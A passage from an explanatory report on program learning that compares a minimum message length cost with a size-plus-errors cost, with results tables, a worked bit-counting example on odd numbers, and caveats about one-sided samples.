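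Other tests varied the share of positive examples from none to all, in training sets of 20 and 50 examples. The MML cost had the higher average accuracy in all 12 combinations, and the difference was significant in 11.

For a further test, they wrote a learner that searches for good programs instead of drawing them at random. A constraint solver combines rules, using straight-line segments to approximate the parts of the MML cost that are not linear. This learner doesn't guarantee the best program, but it gave the following results on data without added noise:

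| Training data | Average gain over size plus errors | Largest loss on any task |
|---|---|---|
| only positive examples | 9.2 points | 4.8 points |
| only negative examples | 25.9 points | 0 points |
| standard tasks | no significant difference | – |

The larger gain comes from learning with only negative examples, where the size-plus-errors cost always selects the empty program. That program's balanced accuracy is 50%, so the MML cost must have averaged about 76%. The MML cost can learn from negative examples because it includes the bits needed to encode which examples are in the sample. Suppose that 0, 4 and 6 are negative examples in the number task and there are no positive ones. Under "f(X) if odd(X)", the sender picks them from the five even numbers, which takes 3.3 bits. Under the empty program, the sender picks them from all ten numbers, which takes 6.9 bits. The rule therefore saves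 3.6 bits, more than the 1.5 bits needed to name the predicate odd, so it gives the shorter message.

That saving is justified only if the observer picked the examples at random from the numbers without f. Sharma and colleagues made their one-sided samples by removing all the positive or all the negative examples from labelled data sets, which nearly satisfies this condition. Someone who collects only positive examples may choose them less randomly, which could reduce the gain or turn it into a loss.

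Sharma and colleagues compared the MML cost only with size plus errors, and Hocquette and Cropper did not include it among the seven costs they tested. The two studies therefore don't show whether the MML cost would beat Error or FnFp on small samples with both positive and negative examples, where those simpler costs also did better than size plus errors.
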